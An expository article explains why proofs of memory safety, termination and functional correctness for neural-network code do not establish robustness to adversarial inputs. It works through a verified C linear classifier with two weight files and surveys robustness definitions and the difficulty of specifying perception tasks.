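# Why formally verified software does not guarantee that a neural network resists adversarial inputs

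## What a proof about a program says, and what an adversarial input is

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input and every run that the stated assumptions allow, whereas testing checks only the inputs it runs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine always terminates and returns the factorial of its input. Today the aviation industry uses formal verification on flight software. Neural networks, whose answers depend on numbers set by a training procedure, came into critical systems much later. Since 2013 researchers have known that a tiny, deliberate change to an image can make an otherwise accurate network misclassify it. Whether a proof about the surrounding software rules this out depends on which property was proved.

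*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) divides any verification problem into three parts: the system S, the environment E in which it operates, and the specification φ, which states the required property precisely. The claim S ∥ E ⊨ φ means that S, running alongside E, satisfies φ. Changing any of the three changes the claim. For example, if the environment in a proof about a brake controller contains only working sensors, the proof does not cover a broken sensor.

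### Three properties of one short program

The following C function adds up the n numbers in an array. It is a shorter version of the example in Software Foundations' *Verif_sumarray*, a chapter of an online textbook on proving C programs correct.

```c
unsigned sumarray(const unsigned a[], int n) {
  unsigned s = 0;
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    s += a[i];
  return s;
}
```

C does not check array subscripts. If i reached n inside the loop, the line `s += a[i]` would read whatever is in memory after the array. *Memory safety* is the property that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use; a buffer overflow violates it. We can prove memory safety here with a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the loop test. The invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. It holds at the start because i is 0 and n is not negative. If it holds at any test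 and the loop continues, then i < n, so a[i] is one of the n elements, and i is still at most n after `i++`. By induction, no pass through the loop reads outside the array. If the programmer had written `i <= n`, a common mistake, the loop would also run with i = n, and the proof would fail because a[n] is outside the array.

The argument assumes that the caller passes a non-negative n and that there is an array of n elements at address a. Such assumptions make up the *precondition*, the part of a specification that constrains the environment. In the textbook's machine-checked version, the proof cannot proceed past a[i] until the user derives from the precondition that the array has n elements.

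Memory safety leaves the answer itself open. With `s = a[i]` in place of `s += a[i]`, the function returns the last element of a non-empty array, and the proof above goes through unchanged. *Functional correctness* is the stronger demand that the program return exactly the result its mathematical definition prescribes. The usual way to state it is to add a *postcondition*, which constrains the output:

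{ n ≥ 0, and a points to n readable elements }
r ← sumarray(a, n)
{ r = a[0] + … + a[n−1], modulo 2³² }

The proof needs a stronger invariant, in which s also equals the sum of the first i elements. The loop ends when its test fails, so i ≥ n. The invariant also gives i ≤ n, so i = n and s is the sum of all the elements.

The specification includes "modulo 2³²" because unsigned 32-bit numbers wrap around. For an array holding 4,294,967,295 and 1, the function returns 0, which is correct under this specification. A caller who wants the ordinary sum must prove separately that it fits in 32 bits. Marché's *Sum of values in an array, C version* verifies a nearly identical routine for signed integers, but sets an option that makes the prover treat machine integers as mathematical ones. Its postcondition has no modulo and the proof does not cover overflow, so the two theorems differ on arrays with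 large sums.

Some properties concern the order of events in time. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, and its linear version has two operators that recur constantly. G p ("always") means that p holds at every point of a run. F p ("eventually") means that p holds at some point, now or later. So

G(request implies F grant)

means that whenever a request occurs, a grant occurs then or afterwards. The formula sets no deadline, and a grant ten years later satisfies it. The rulebook of a yearly contest between verification tools, SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, states the contest's properties in the same notation. F end means that every run reaches the end of the program. G valid-deref means that no run ever follows an invalid pointer, which makes part of memory safety a temporal property too. One finite run is enough to refute G valid-deref, whereas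 only an infinite run can refute F end.

The summing function satisfies F end, meaning it eventually finishes, because n − i falls by one on each pass and the loop stops when n − i reaches zero. If the function runs inside a server that adds up arrays for its clients, a sensible property to prove is G(request implies F reply), which means that every request eventually gets a reply. But a server that answers 0 to every request also satisfies this property, so proving it does not show that the replies are correct.

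### How tools reach such proofs, and what the proofs take for granted

Rice's theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Urban and Miné (2021) write in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that every tool must therefore lack at least one of full automation, generality, and completeness (the ability to prove every true property of the kind it handles). The main families of methods differ in which of these they lack.

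Model checking explores every state that a finite model of the system can reach and checks the temporal formula against all of them. It is sound and complete for that model, meaning that it can prove the formula exactly when the formula is true of the model. Ten 32-bit variables have 2³²⁰ combinations of values, so for most software someone has to build a smaller model, and the result then holds for that model. Bounded model checking, a popular variant, works directly on the code but follows runs only up to a fixed length, so it is good at finding errors that occur early but cannot prove that none occur later.

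Abstract interpretation runs the program on sets of values instead of single ones. For the loop above, an analyser might keep only an interval for i and establish that i lies between 0 and n − 1 whenever the body executes. When it cannot compute a set exactly, it uses a larger one that still contains every value the program can produce. If no value in the set breaks the rule, the program never does. Otherwise, the analyser raises an alarm, which may be false. Urban and Miné describe one such analyser, Astrée, as checking avionics programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms.

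Theorem proving takes more human work. In its deductive form, a programmer annotates the code with preconditions, postconditions and invariants, a tool turns these into logical formulas, and automatic solvers try to prove the formulas. For Marché's summing routine, three solvers each proved the safety formula and the result formula in under a quarter of a second, but two general lemmas about sums had to be proved by induction in Coq. Coq is a *proof assistant*, a program in which a person builds a proof step by step while a small core checks each step. With enough skilled labour, proof assistants can handle very demanding properties. Xavier Leroy's C compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4 both have proofs of this kind.

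Each of these results rests on a *trusted base*, which is everything the proof depends on without proving, such as the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and the proof checker. The textbook proof of the summing function is about C source code, which a faulty compiler could still turn into a wrong program. The CompCert compiler has its own correctness proof, which can be combined with the proof about the source to give a guarantee about the assembly code. This removes the compiler from the trusted base, but the processor remains. CompCert's proof also assumes that the source contains no undefined behaviour, such as an out-of-bounds access. Urban and Miné report that in avionics Astrée is used to establish this, and that proofs of individual functions with another tool, Frama-C, likewise assume valid pointers. A proof of functional correctness may therefore assume memory safety without proving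 it.

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports how automatic tools performed in the 2026 Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). The competition had 36,402 tasks in C, each pairing a program with one of six properties, and each run had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory. A tool could solve a task either by proving the property or by correctly identifying a violation. The table gives the top-ranked tool in five of the categories. In most tasks in the first category, the property is that the program never calls a designated error function, which SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* writes as `G ! call(reach_error())`.

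| Category | Tasks | Top-ranked tool | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error function never reached | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 3,834 (92%) | 0 | 2 |
| No signed overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 (82%) | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 1 | 0 |
| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 (44%) | 0 | 0 |

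Checking memory safety looks close to routine on these benchmarks. The last row draws on real code, such as Linux device drivers and the BusyBox utilities, and there the best tool solved fewer than half of the tasks. Beyer and Strejček describe even the best tools as "far from solving all benchmarks". The final column counts wrong proofs, in which a tool declared a faulty program correct. The organisers deduct 32 points for each wrong proof and award 2 for a correct one. Symbiotic won its category despite two wrong proofs. A method that is sound on paper can still be implemented unsoundly, which is one reason to count the checking tool in the trusted base.

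### Neural networks and adversarial inputs

A neural network is also a program. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by constants, adds up the products and another constant, and usually applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. In matrix notation, such a layer turns x into ReLU(Wx + b). The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the network's answer, the *class*, is the label with the highest score.

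The numbers in W and b, called the *weights*, determine which function the network computes. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets them by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the network's answers mostly match the labels. *Inference* is running the trained network on an input to get its output.

A toy network has two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B. A's score is ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and B's is ReLU(2x₂ − x₁). For the input (0.6, 0.5) the scores are 0.7 and 0.4, so the class is A. The *margin*, the gap between the highest score and a competing one, is 0.3.

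Whether a change to an input is small depends on how the distance between inputs is measured. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) lists the four distances in common use. L₀ counts how many pixels changed, L₁ adds up the sizes of the changes, L₂ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. If every pixel shifts by 0.1, the L∞ distance is 0.1, but L₂ is 2.8, L₁ is 78.4 and L₀ is 784. If one black pixel turns white, all four distances equal 1. A limit of 0.1 in L∞ therefore allows only the first change, while a limit of 1 in L₀ allows only the second.

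An *adversarial input* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. Dreossi and colleagues break the attacker's task into three constraints: the altered input must be admissible (for example, its pixel values must be ones an image can have), it must be close enough to the original, and it must change the model's behaviour in the way the attacker wants, which may mean producing one particular wrong class or any wrong class. In the toy network, changing each pixel by 0.06, from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.54, 0.56), changes the scores to 0.52 and 0.58, so the class is now B.

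*Local robustness* is the property that no such input exists near a given one. For an input x and a *perturbation bound* ε, the largest change that the claim covers, it reads:

for all x′: if distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, then class(x′) = class(x).

The toy network is locally robust at (0.6, 0.5) with ε = 0.04 in L∞. Throughout this square of inputs, both quantities inside the ReLUs are positive, so the score for A minus the score for B is 3(x₁ − x₂). Since x₁ is at least 0.56 and x₂ is at most 0.54, this margin is at least 0.06. With ε = 0.06 the property is false, and the altered input above is a counterexample. Larger networks have far more ReLUs, each of which may be on or off, so there are soon too many cases to check by hand. According to *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021), the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

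The formula has the same form as the specification of the summing function. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) both define a network's specification as a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. In the terms of Dreossi and colleagues, the network is the system, the attacker is the environment and robustness is the specification.

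The formula is also narrower than the word "robust" suggests. It covers a single input x, so a proof for one photograph does not apply to any other. It requires the network's answer to be stable but not necessarily correct. A network that mistakes a particular dog for a cat can be locally robust at that picture. Somebody also has to choose the bound ε. Meng and colleagues point out that we learn little about real robustness from a negligible bound, while a very large one may allow the image to change so much that a new class is the reasonable answer.

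Suppose a program reads an image, runs a trained network on it and reports a class. One could prove that the program never reads outside its memory, that it returns exactly the class determined by the network's weights, that it eventually returns an answer for every image, or that its answer is locally robust at a given image. The first three properties do not imply the fourth.

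## A proved-correct program that an adversarial input still fools

A linear classifier is small enough to check by hand. It multiplies each pixel x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the products and a constant b, and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total, s = w·x + b. In C:

```c
int classify(const double w[], double b, const double x[], int n) {
  double s = 0.0;
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
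    s += w[i] * x[i];
  s += b;
  return s > 0;
}
```

The image x has n = 1,000 pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The function returns class 1 if s is positive and class 0 otherwise. The weights are stored in a file, separate from the code. The surrounding program reads them and passes them to the function, so the same function can run different trained classifiers.

The specification has the same form as the one for the summing function:

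{ 0 ≤ n ≤ 1000; w and x each point to n readable numbers, all between −1 and 1 }
c ← classify(w, b, x, n)
{ c = 1 if w·x + b > 0, and c = 0 otherwise }

The earlier proof works here almost unchanged, with the sum of the first i products replacing the sum of the first i elements. It again establishes memory safety, termination and the postcondition, and no step depends on the values of the weights.

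This proof treats the arithmetic as exact, whereas a real processor rounds after each operation. In *Scalar product of vectors using floating-point numbers*, Marché and Nguyen verified essentially the same loop with rounding included. They proved that for any two arrays of 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, the computed sum is within about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ of the exact one. The scores in the next example are at least 0.05 from zero, so rounding cannot change the class there.

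Similar theorems exist for larger operations, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector, which is mostly what a neural network's layers do. In *LAProof*, Kellison, Appel and colleagues used Coq to prove that a C routine for this operation is correct and accurate. Their routine handles sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero. A later version also covers dense matrices, according to the package listing of Rocq, as Coq is now called. The matrix is a variable in these theorems, just as w is in the specification above.

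### One theorem and two weight files

Weight file A contains 1,000 weights of size 0.01 with alternating signs, and b = 0.2. The image is grey, with every pixel at 0.5. The 500 positive weights contribute 2.5 and the 500 negative ones −2.5, so s = 0.2 and the class is 1.

An attacker may change each pixel by up to ε = 0.03, about eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight to 0.47 and raises every pixel with a negative weight to 0.53. The positive weights now contribute 2.35 and the negative ones −2.65. The score falls by 0.3, to −0.1, and the class changes to 0.

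Weight file B is a copy of A with 250 of the positive weights and 250 of the negative ones set to zero. The grey image still scores 0.2, but only 500 pixels now affect the score. The same attack therefore lowers it by 0.15, and no other change within the bound lowers it more, so the score stays at or above 0.05 and the class stays 1.

| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 1,000 | 500 |
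| Sum of weight magnitudes | 10 | 5 |
| Score of the grey image | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowest score within ε = 0.03 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| Does the theorem about `classify` hold? | yes | yes |
| Locally robust at the grey image? | no | yes |

The theorem holds for all weights between −1 and 1, including those in both files. With file A, the function is correct even on the altered image, because the formula gives −0.1, so the correct class under the specification is 0, which the function returns. The theorem implies neither local robustness nor its absence, because file A is not locally robust at the grey image and file B is.

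A proof of robustness has to use some fact about the weights, so a stronger theorem about the code would not help if it still held for every weight file. One could prove the function correct down to the last bit, compile it with CompCert and verify the processor, and file A would remain a counterexample. This extra work would only make it more certain that the machine computes −0.1.

### Why many small changes add up

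For a linear classifier, a single number is enough. Suppose the attacker adds η_i to pixel i, where η_i lies between −ε and ε. The score changes by

w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

Each term is at least −ε|w_i|, and the attacker reaches this minimum by moving the pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. The score can therefore fall by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weight magnitudes. If no pixel is within ε of pure black or white, an image with a positive score s keeps its class under every allowed change exactly when s > ε‖w‖₁. For the grey image, file A first fails at ε = 0.02 and file B at ε = 0.04.

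Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an attacker can change the score more when the input has more dimensions. If the weights on n pixels have average magnitude m, the largest fall in the score is εmn. This grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the limit ε on the change to each pixel stays the same. With weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.03, an attacker can move the score by 0.003 if there are 10 pixels, by 0.3 if there are 1,000 and by 30 if there are 100,000.

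Random changes, by contrast, mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel of the grey image goes up or down by 0.03, the change in file A's score has mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 × 0.03 × √1000, or about 0.0095. The score must fall by 0.2, which is 21 standard deviations, to flip the class. In practice, a tester who tried random noise would never see the classifier fail, but an attacker who knows the signs of the weights succeeds on the first attempt.

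An image is vulnerable when its score is small compared with ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weight magnitudes. A large number of pixels does not by itself make a classifier fragile. For example, a classifier that separates bright images from dark ones, with 1,000 weights of +0.01 and b = −5, also has ‖w‖₁ = 10. But an image with every pixel at 0.8 scores 3, and the attack removes only 0.3 of that. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives an attack for the case b = 0 in which moving every pixel by 2|s|/‖w‖₁ in the harmful direction changes the score from s to −s. The same step works with a non-zero b. For file A it is 0.04 per pixel, and it turns 0.2 into −0.2. The textbook also requires that the image's true class stay the same.

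### The first adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured in L₂, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard in general, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. For every network and every image they tried, they found a misclassified version that a person could hardly tell from the original.

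On MNIST they measured the average size of the changes needed to reduce a model's accuracy on its training images to zero. One small network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) misclassified 1.64% of ordinary test images, and the typical change needed per pixel was 0.058. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in that network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

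Three of their models were linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly the training procedure penalised large weights:

| Penalty on large weights | Errors on ordinary test images | Change needed for zero accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.14 |

This is a real counterpart to files A and B. One program could run all three classifiers, and a correctness proof for it would apply equally to each, yet fooling the last took changes more than twice as large as fooling the first. The extra resistance came with nearly three times as many errors on unaltered images.

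Some of the altered images also worked against other models. Images that Szegedy and colleagues optimised against the small network caused an error rate of 6.6% in a larger network of the same type and 28.9% in the linear classifier with the weakest penalty. Images optimised against the larger network caused an error rate of 20.3% in the small one. A relatively large fraction of adversarial images also fooled networks trained on none of the same images as the original. An attacker who cannot read a weight file can therefore train a substitute network, optimise images against it, and then use them on the target. Software that keeps the weights secret makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

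Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they behave too much like linear classifiers, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as researchers first suspected. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 against the correct class, as in the attack on file A, raised the error rate to 99%. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, but people can still read such digits easily.

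For a deep network, the attack uses the *gradient* instead of the weights. The gradient measures how fast the network's training error grows as each pixel increases. The attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε = 0.25, this *fast gradient sign method* raised one network's error rate on digits from 0.94% to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in these wrong answers was 97.6%.

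It is less clear whether linearity explains the failures of deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted", but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported evidence against it. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. In the paper's test, they lay in different regions, and the attack direction crossed significantly more region boundaries than a random direction did.

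So εmn is exact for `classify` but at best a rough guide for a deep network. The argument from the two weight files holds however this dispute ends, because it requires only one program that is robust with some weights and not with others.

### Robustness as a property of code and weights together

A good objection to all this is that once the weights are fixed, the code and weights form a single program, and robustness is a property of that program like any other. *Verifying Robustness* (2024), a set of University of Pennsylvania lecture slides, presents a network as a straight-line program, meaning one without loops, and robustness checking as ordinary program verification. The precondition is a range for each pixel, and the postcondition is the expected class. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) likewise analyses a network's code together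 with its trained weights.

Such a property can even be an assertion in C, a form that Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, use for their test programs. For file A at the grey image it would look like this:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < 1000; i++)
  assume(0.47 <= x[i] && x[i] <= 0.53);
assert(classify(w_A, 0.2, x, 1000) == 1);
```

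The `assume` line restricts the verifier to images that satisfy the condition, so x stands for every image within 0.03 of plain grey. A sound and complete verifier would refute the assertion for file A and prove it for file B.

Proofs of memory safety, termination and functional correctness do not establish that a neural network resists adversarial inputs. Formal verification can establish this, and "formally verified" could in principle mean that someone has proved it, but proving it is a different kind of task.

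The correctness theorem for `classify` remains true when somebody retrains the classifier and loads the new weights, but the robustness assertion covers only one weight file, one image and one bound. New weights or a new image therefore require a new proof. Nobody can list in advance every image a camera will produce, so the designers of a camera system would need either a program that checks each image as it arrives or a theorem about all images at once.

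The assertion is also usually much harder to prove than the correctness of the loop. A few invariants cover every pass of the loop, and in Marché and Nguyen's version, automatic solvers proved all the resulting formulas, with only two assertions requiring a specialised tool for rounding errors. For a linear classifier, proving the assertion only requires adding up 1,000 magnitudes, but networks with hidden layers have no such shortcut because their ReLUs create too many cases. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%.

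Finally, when a verifier refutes the robustness assertion for file A, it returns an image that every line of the code handles as specified, so there is no faulty line to fix. By contrast, if the programmer of `classify` had written `i <= n`, a verifier would report an out-of-bounds read, and deleting the `=` would repair it.

No single weight in the file is wrong, though one could call the file as a whole defective. Setting one weight to zero reduces the largest change an attacker can make to the score by only 0.0003. To make the grey image robust at ε = 0.03 by zeroing weights alone, while keeping its score at 0.2, one would have to zero at least 334 of them, half positive and half negative.

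Such a repair also changes the classifier's answers on other images. For example, brightening the grey image from 0.5 to 0.6 at the 250 pixels whose negative weights are missing from file B produces a score of −0.05 with file A and 0.2 with file B, so the two files give different classes. If file A's class was correct, the repair has introduced an error. In the extreme case, a file with every weight at zero and b = 0.2 would pass any robustness check because the classifier would return class 1 for every image, much like the server that answers 0 to every request.

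In practice, the remedy is more training. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that standard training does not require resistance to adversarial changes, and that this "must be encoded in the training procedure somehow". When they added adversarial images to the training of the network that had misclassified 89.4% of them, the error rate on such images fell to 17.9%. When the retrained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest also using the counterexamples that a verifier finds for further training. Unlike a software patch, which removes the fault it targets, retraining only made these failures less common.

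### Robustness around one image and robustness everywhere

The assertion for file A contains the number 1, the class of the unaltered grey image. Because that image is fixed, its class can be computed once and written into the specification. Each altered image can then be checked on its own with a single run of the classifier. For this reason, *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) treats local robustness as an ordinary safety property.

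*Global robustness* makes the original image a variable as well:

for all x and x′: if distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′).

A counterexample to this formula needs two runs, on nearby images, that end in different classes. Athavale and colleagues call such a formula a 2-safety property. Some security requirements have the same structure, such as the rule that changing a password must not change what a program shows to other users. The standard way to check a 2-safety property is *self-composition*, in which the verifier analyses two copies of the program side by side and compares their results. For `classify`, this would mean calling the function on x and on x′ and asserting that the answers are equal. According to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), the verifiers available in 2017 could not check global robustness, but later work has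 shown that checking it is feasible.

However, the formula is too strong if taken literally. Suppose a classifier assigns class 1 to one image and class 0 to another. The first image can be changed into the second in steps no larger than ε. The class must change at some step, and the images just before and after that step violate the formula. So for every positive ε, only a classifier that gives every image the same class is globally robust, and file B fails along with file A.

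Athavale and colleagues weaken the requirement so that it applies only where the network is confident. If the network's confidence in its class for x exceeds a threshold κ, every x′ within ε must receive the same class. Images near the boundary may then change class if the network's confidence there is low.

For `classify`, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the usual way to turn the score s into a probability for class 1. The rule s > ε‖w‖₁ then gives a confidence threshold κ that is valid for all images. With ε = 0.03, file A satisfies the weakened property for κ = 57.4% and file B for κ = 53.7%. The grey image has a confidence of 55.0%, so the guarantee covers it under file B but not under file A. The global statement depends on the weights, as the local one did.

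A deep network may need a far higher threshold. The network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked gave wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%, so at ε = 0.25 its threshold would have to be at least about 97%. Athavale and colleagues' method can search for the lowest threshold at which a given network satisfies the property. The guarantee covers fewer images as that threshold rises.

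## Why the desired behaviour of a perception network is hard to specify

Local and global robustness both compare a network's answers with one another, but the designers of a driver-assistance camera want answers that match what is in front of the car. Proving that a program's answers are right requires a formula for the right answer.

For many programs this formula is short. A routine that sorts an array in place has the following complete specification:

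{ n ≥ 0, and a points to n elements with values v[0], …, v[n−1] }
sort(a, n)
{ a[0] ≤ a[1] ≤ … ≤ a[n−1], and a holds the values of v in some order }

The second half of the postcondition is necessary because a routine that fills the array with zeros also leaves it in order. Together, the two halves determine the result for every array without specifying a sorting method.

For a pedestrian detector, the same template gives:

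{ x is an image from the camera }
c ← detect(x)
{ c = 1 if x shows a pedestrian, and c = 0 otherwise }

Nobody knows how to turn "this image shows a pedestrian" into a condition on pixel values. The condition would have to hold for a person in a dark coat at night and for a child half behind a parked car, but not for a life-size figure on a poster. A hand-written detector would face the same difficulty. If somebody found such a condition and a computer could evaluate it, the condition would itself be a perfect detector, and there would be no reason to train a network.

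### The argument of Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list specification as one of five obstacles to proving AI systems correct. They think a specification for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects is hard to write, and may be impossible if the task involves "a version of the Turing test", that is, if success depends on human judgement.

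A later revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses the example of an automatic emergency brake, in which a neural network processes camera images and sends its output to the brake controller. One difficulty in specifying the network's behaviour is the lack of a definition of a pedestrian. Another is that a system normally either satisfies a formal specification or doesn't, whereas machine learning uses costs and rewards, which a designer may have to trade off against each other. Even a requirement such as "at most 1% of answers are wrong" is about an average, so it is neither true nor false until somebody specifies which images the average covers.

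Third, labelled data often serve as the only specification. People label the training images, and the network is supposed to reproduce those labels. This fixes the right answer for very few inputs. MNIST has 60,000 labelled training images of digits, but with 256 grey levels per pixel there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of that size. A program that stores the 60,000 images with their labels and answers "7" to everything else satisfies this specification. People expect a trained network to do better on new images, and it usually does, but that expectation is not written down in a form that a prover could use.

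The lack of a precise specification for the network also affects proofs about the rest of the system. Engineers usually verify a large system piece by piece, proving a guarantee for each piece on the assumption that the others' guarantees hold. For example, they could prove that the controller stops the car in time provided that the detector reports every pedestrian within 50 metres. That condition is the detector's guarantee, and stating it formally requires a definition of "pedestrian".

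Seshia and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by specifying the whole vehicle instead of the network. Seshia, in *Principles for Verified Learning Based CPS*, a set of slides on cyber-physical systems, gives the rule

G(dist(ego vehicle, env object) > Δ)

which means that the vehicle always stays more than Δ away from any object around it. This rule mentions neither pixels nor pedestrians, and an engineer can write it down today. Proving it requires a mathematical model of the road, the other traffic and the camera, and whether the car keeps its distance still depends on how often the network overlooks an obstacle.

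### Stable answers in place of right ones

Researchers who want to prove something about the network by itself mostly study local robustness. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) describes robustness as one of the most pervasive properties in the field. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), this is because a specification of the right output for images and text is often impractical or impossible to write, while local robustness remains well defined. Its formula uses only the network's own answers and a distance between inputs, both of which can be computed.

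The drawback is that a wrong answer can pass. Suppose a linear pedestrian detector has weights whose magnitudes add up to 10, and it gives a score of −2 to a photograph of a person in a dark coat. By the rule from the previous section, its answer, "no pedestrian", is provably stable for every change of up to 0.2 per pixel. If the score had been −0.3, which is closer to the right answer, the proof would cover changes of only up to 0.03 per pixel, so a wrong answer gets a stronger guarantee when its score is further from correct.

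Textbook definitions differ on this point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines an adversarial example as an input within ε of x that the network does not give the true label y. It calls x robust when no point of the network's decision boundary lies within ε of x. The photograph above is robust by the second definition, but it is already an adversarial example by the first, because the network mislabels it without any change.

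A common fix is to count a robustness proof only if the network's answer for the unaltered test image matches the label. The percentage of test images that pass both checks is the network's *certified accuracy*. This measure treats each image's label as correct for the whole ball around it, which is valid only if every image in the ball belongs to the same class. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) calls a change *consistent* if it does not alter the true class, and observes that most practical work on robustness in computer vision assumes that all the changes it considers are consistent.

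### What lies outside the ball

Many harmless changes to an image are large when measured pixel by pixel. Shifting a crisp white digit one pixel to the right turns some black pixels white, so the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. Rotating the digit by ten degrees has the same effect, because a point ten pixels from the centre moves 1.7 pixels. No proof for an L∞ ball with ε below 1 covers either change.

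Weight file B from the previous section shows how little a proof for a ball implies about patches and lighting. Half of its 1,000 weights are zero, and the magnitudes of the others add up to 5. A change of 0.03 per pixel can therefore lower the grey image's score of 0.2 by at most 0.15, so the file is provably robust there for ε = 0.03. A sticker that turns pixels fully black or white moves each one by 0.5, which can lower the score by 0.005 per pixel. Changing 41 well-chosen pixels out of 1,000 therefore lowers the score to −0.005 and changes the class. Brightening the whole image from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves the score unchanged, because the positive and negative weights cancel. Both changes are far outside the ball, so the robustness proof does not distinguish the harmful one from the harmless one.

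Networks also tend to be robust only up to about the size of change they were trained against. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which a digit classifier trained against changes of 0.3 had very little resistance to changes of 0.4.

Local robustness also doesn't specify how the network should behave on inputs far from any checked image. Even if a verifier proved local robustness with ε = 0.1 at all 60,000 MNIST training images, the regions covered by these proofs would together fill less than 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the space of possible images. This figure exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of that space is noise that no camera would produce, but nobody has a formula that separates the noise from the realistic images.

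*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses an artificial task to show what can go wrong. A classifier must tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. Here the true class does have a formula, the length of the vector. The paper's classifier computes the length from only 490 of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold. On a random point, the ten ignored coordinates account for about 2% of the squared length, so the computed lengths are near 0.99 and 1.29, and accuracy on test data is close to 100%. But an attacker can move any point along the outer sphere, increasing the ignored coordinates and shrinking the others, until the classifier places it on the inner one. Random test data would practically never include such a point.

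### Changes inside the ball that should alter the answer

The same classifier also fails in the opposite direction. The attacker takes a point on the inner sphere and lengthens it only in the coordinates the classifier ignores, until it reaches the outer sphere. This changes the true class but not the classifier's answer. If the change stays within ε, Tramèr and colleagues call the resulting input an *invariance adversarial example*. A robustness verifier does not flag it, because the answer is stable, as the property requires.

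A simple example is a classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. If an image of a 1 contains only black and white pixels, this thresholding removes any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, so the network that follows receives the same input and gives the same answer. This proves local robustness with ε = 0.4, and unlike the proof for `classify`, it works for any weights. But extra strokes of brightness 0.4 can make a person read the 1 as a 4, while the classifier's answer cannot change. Jacobsen and colleagues show a real pair of images that a person labels differently but that become identical after thresholding.

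If a ball contains two images with different true classes, proving that the network is robust on that ball also proves that it misclassifies at least one of them.

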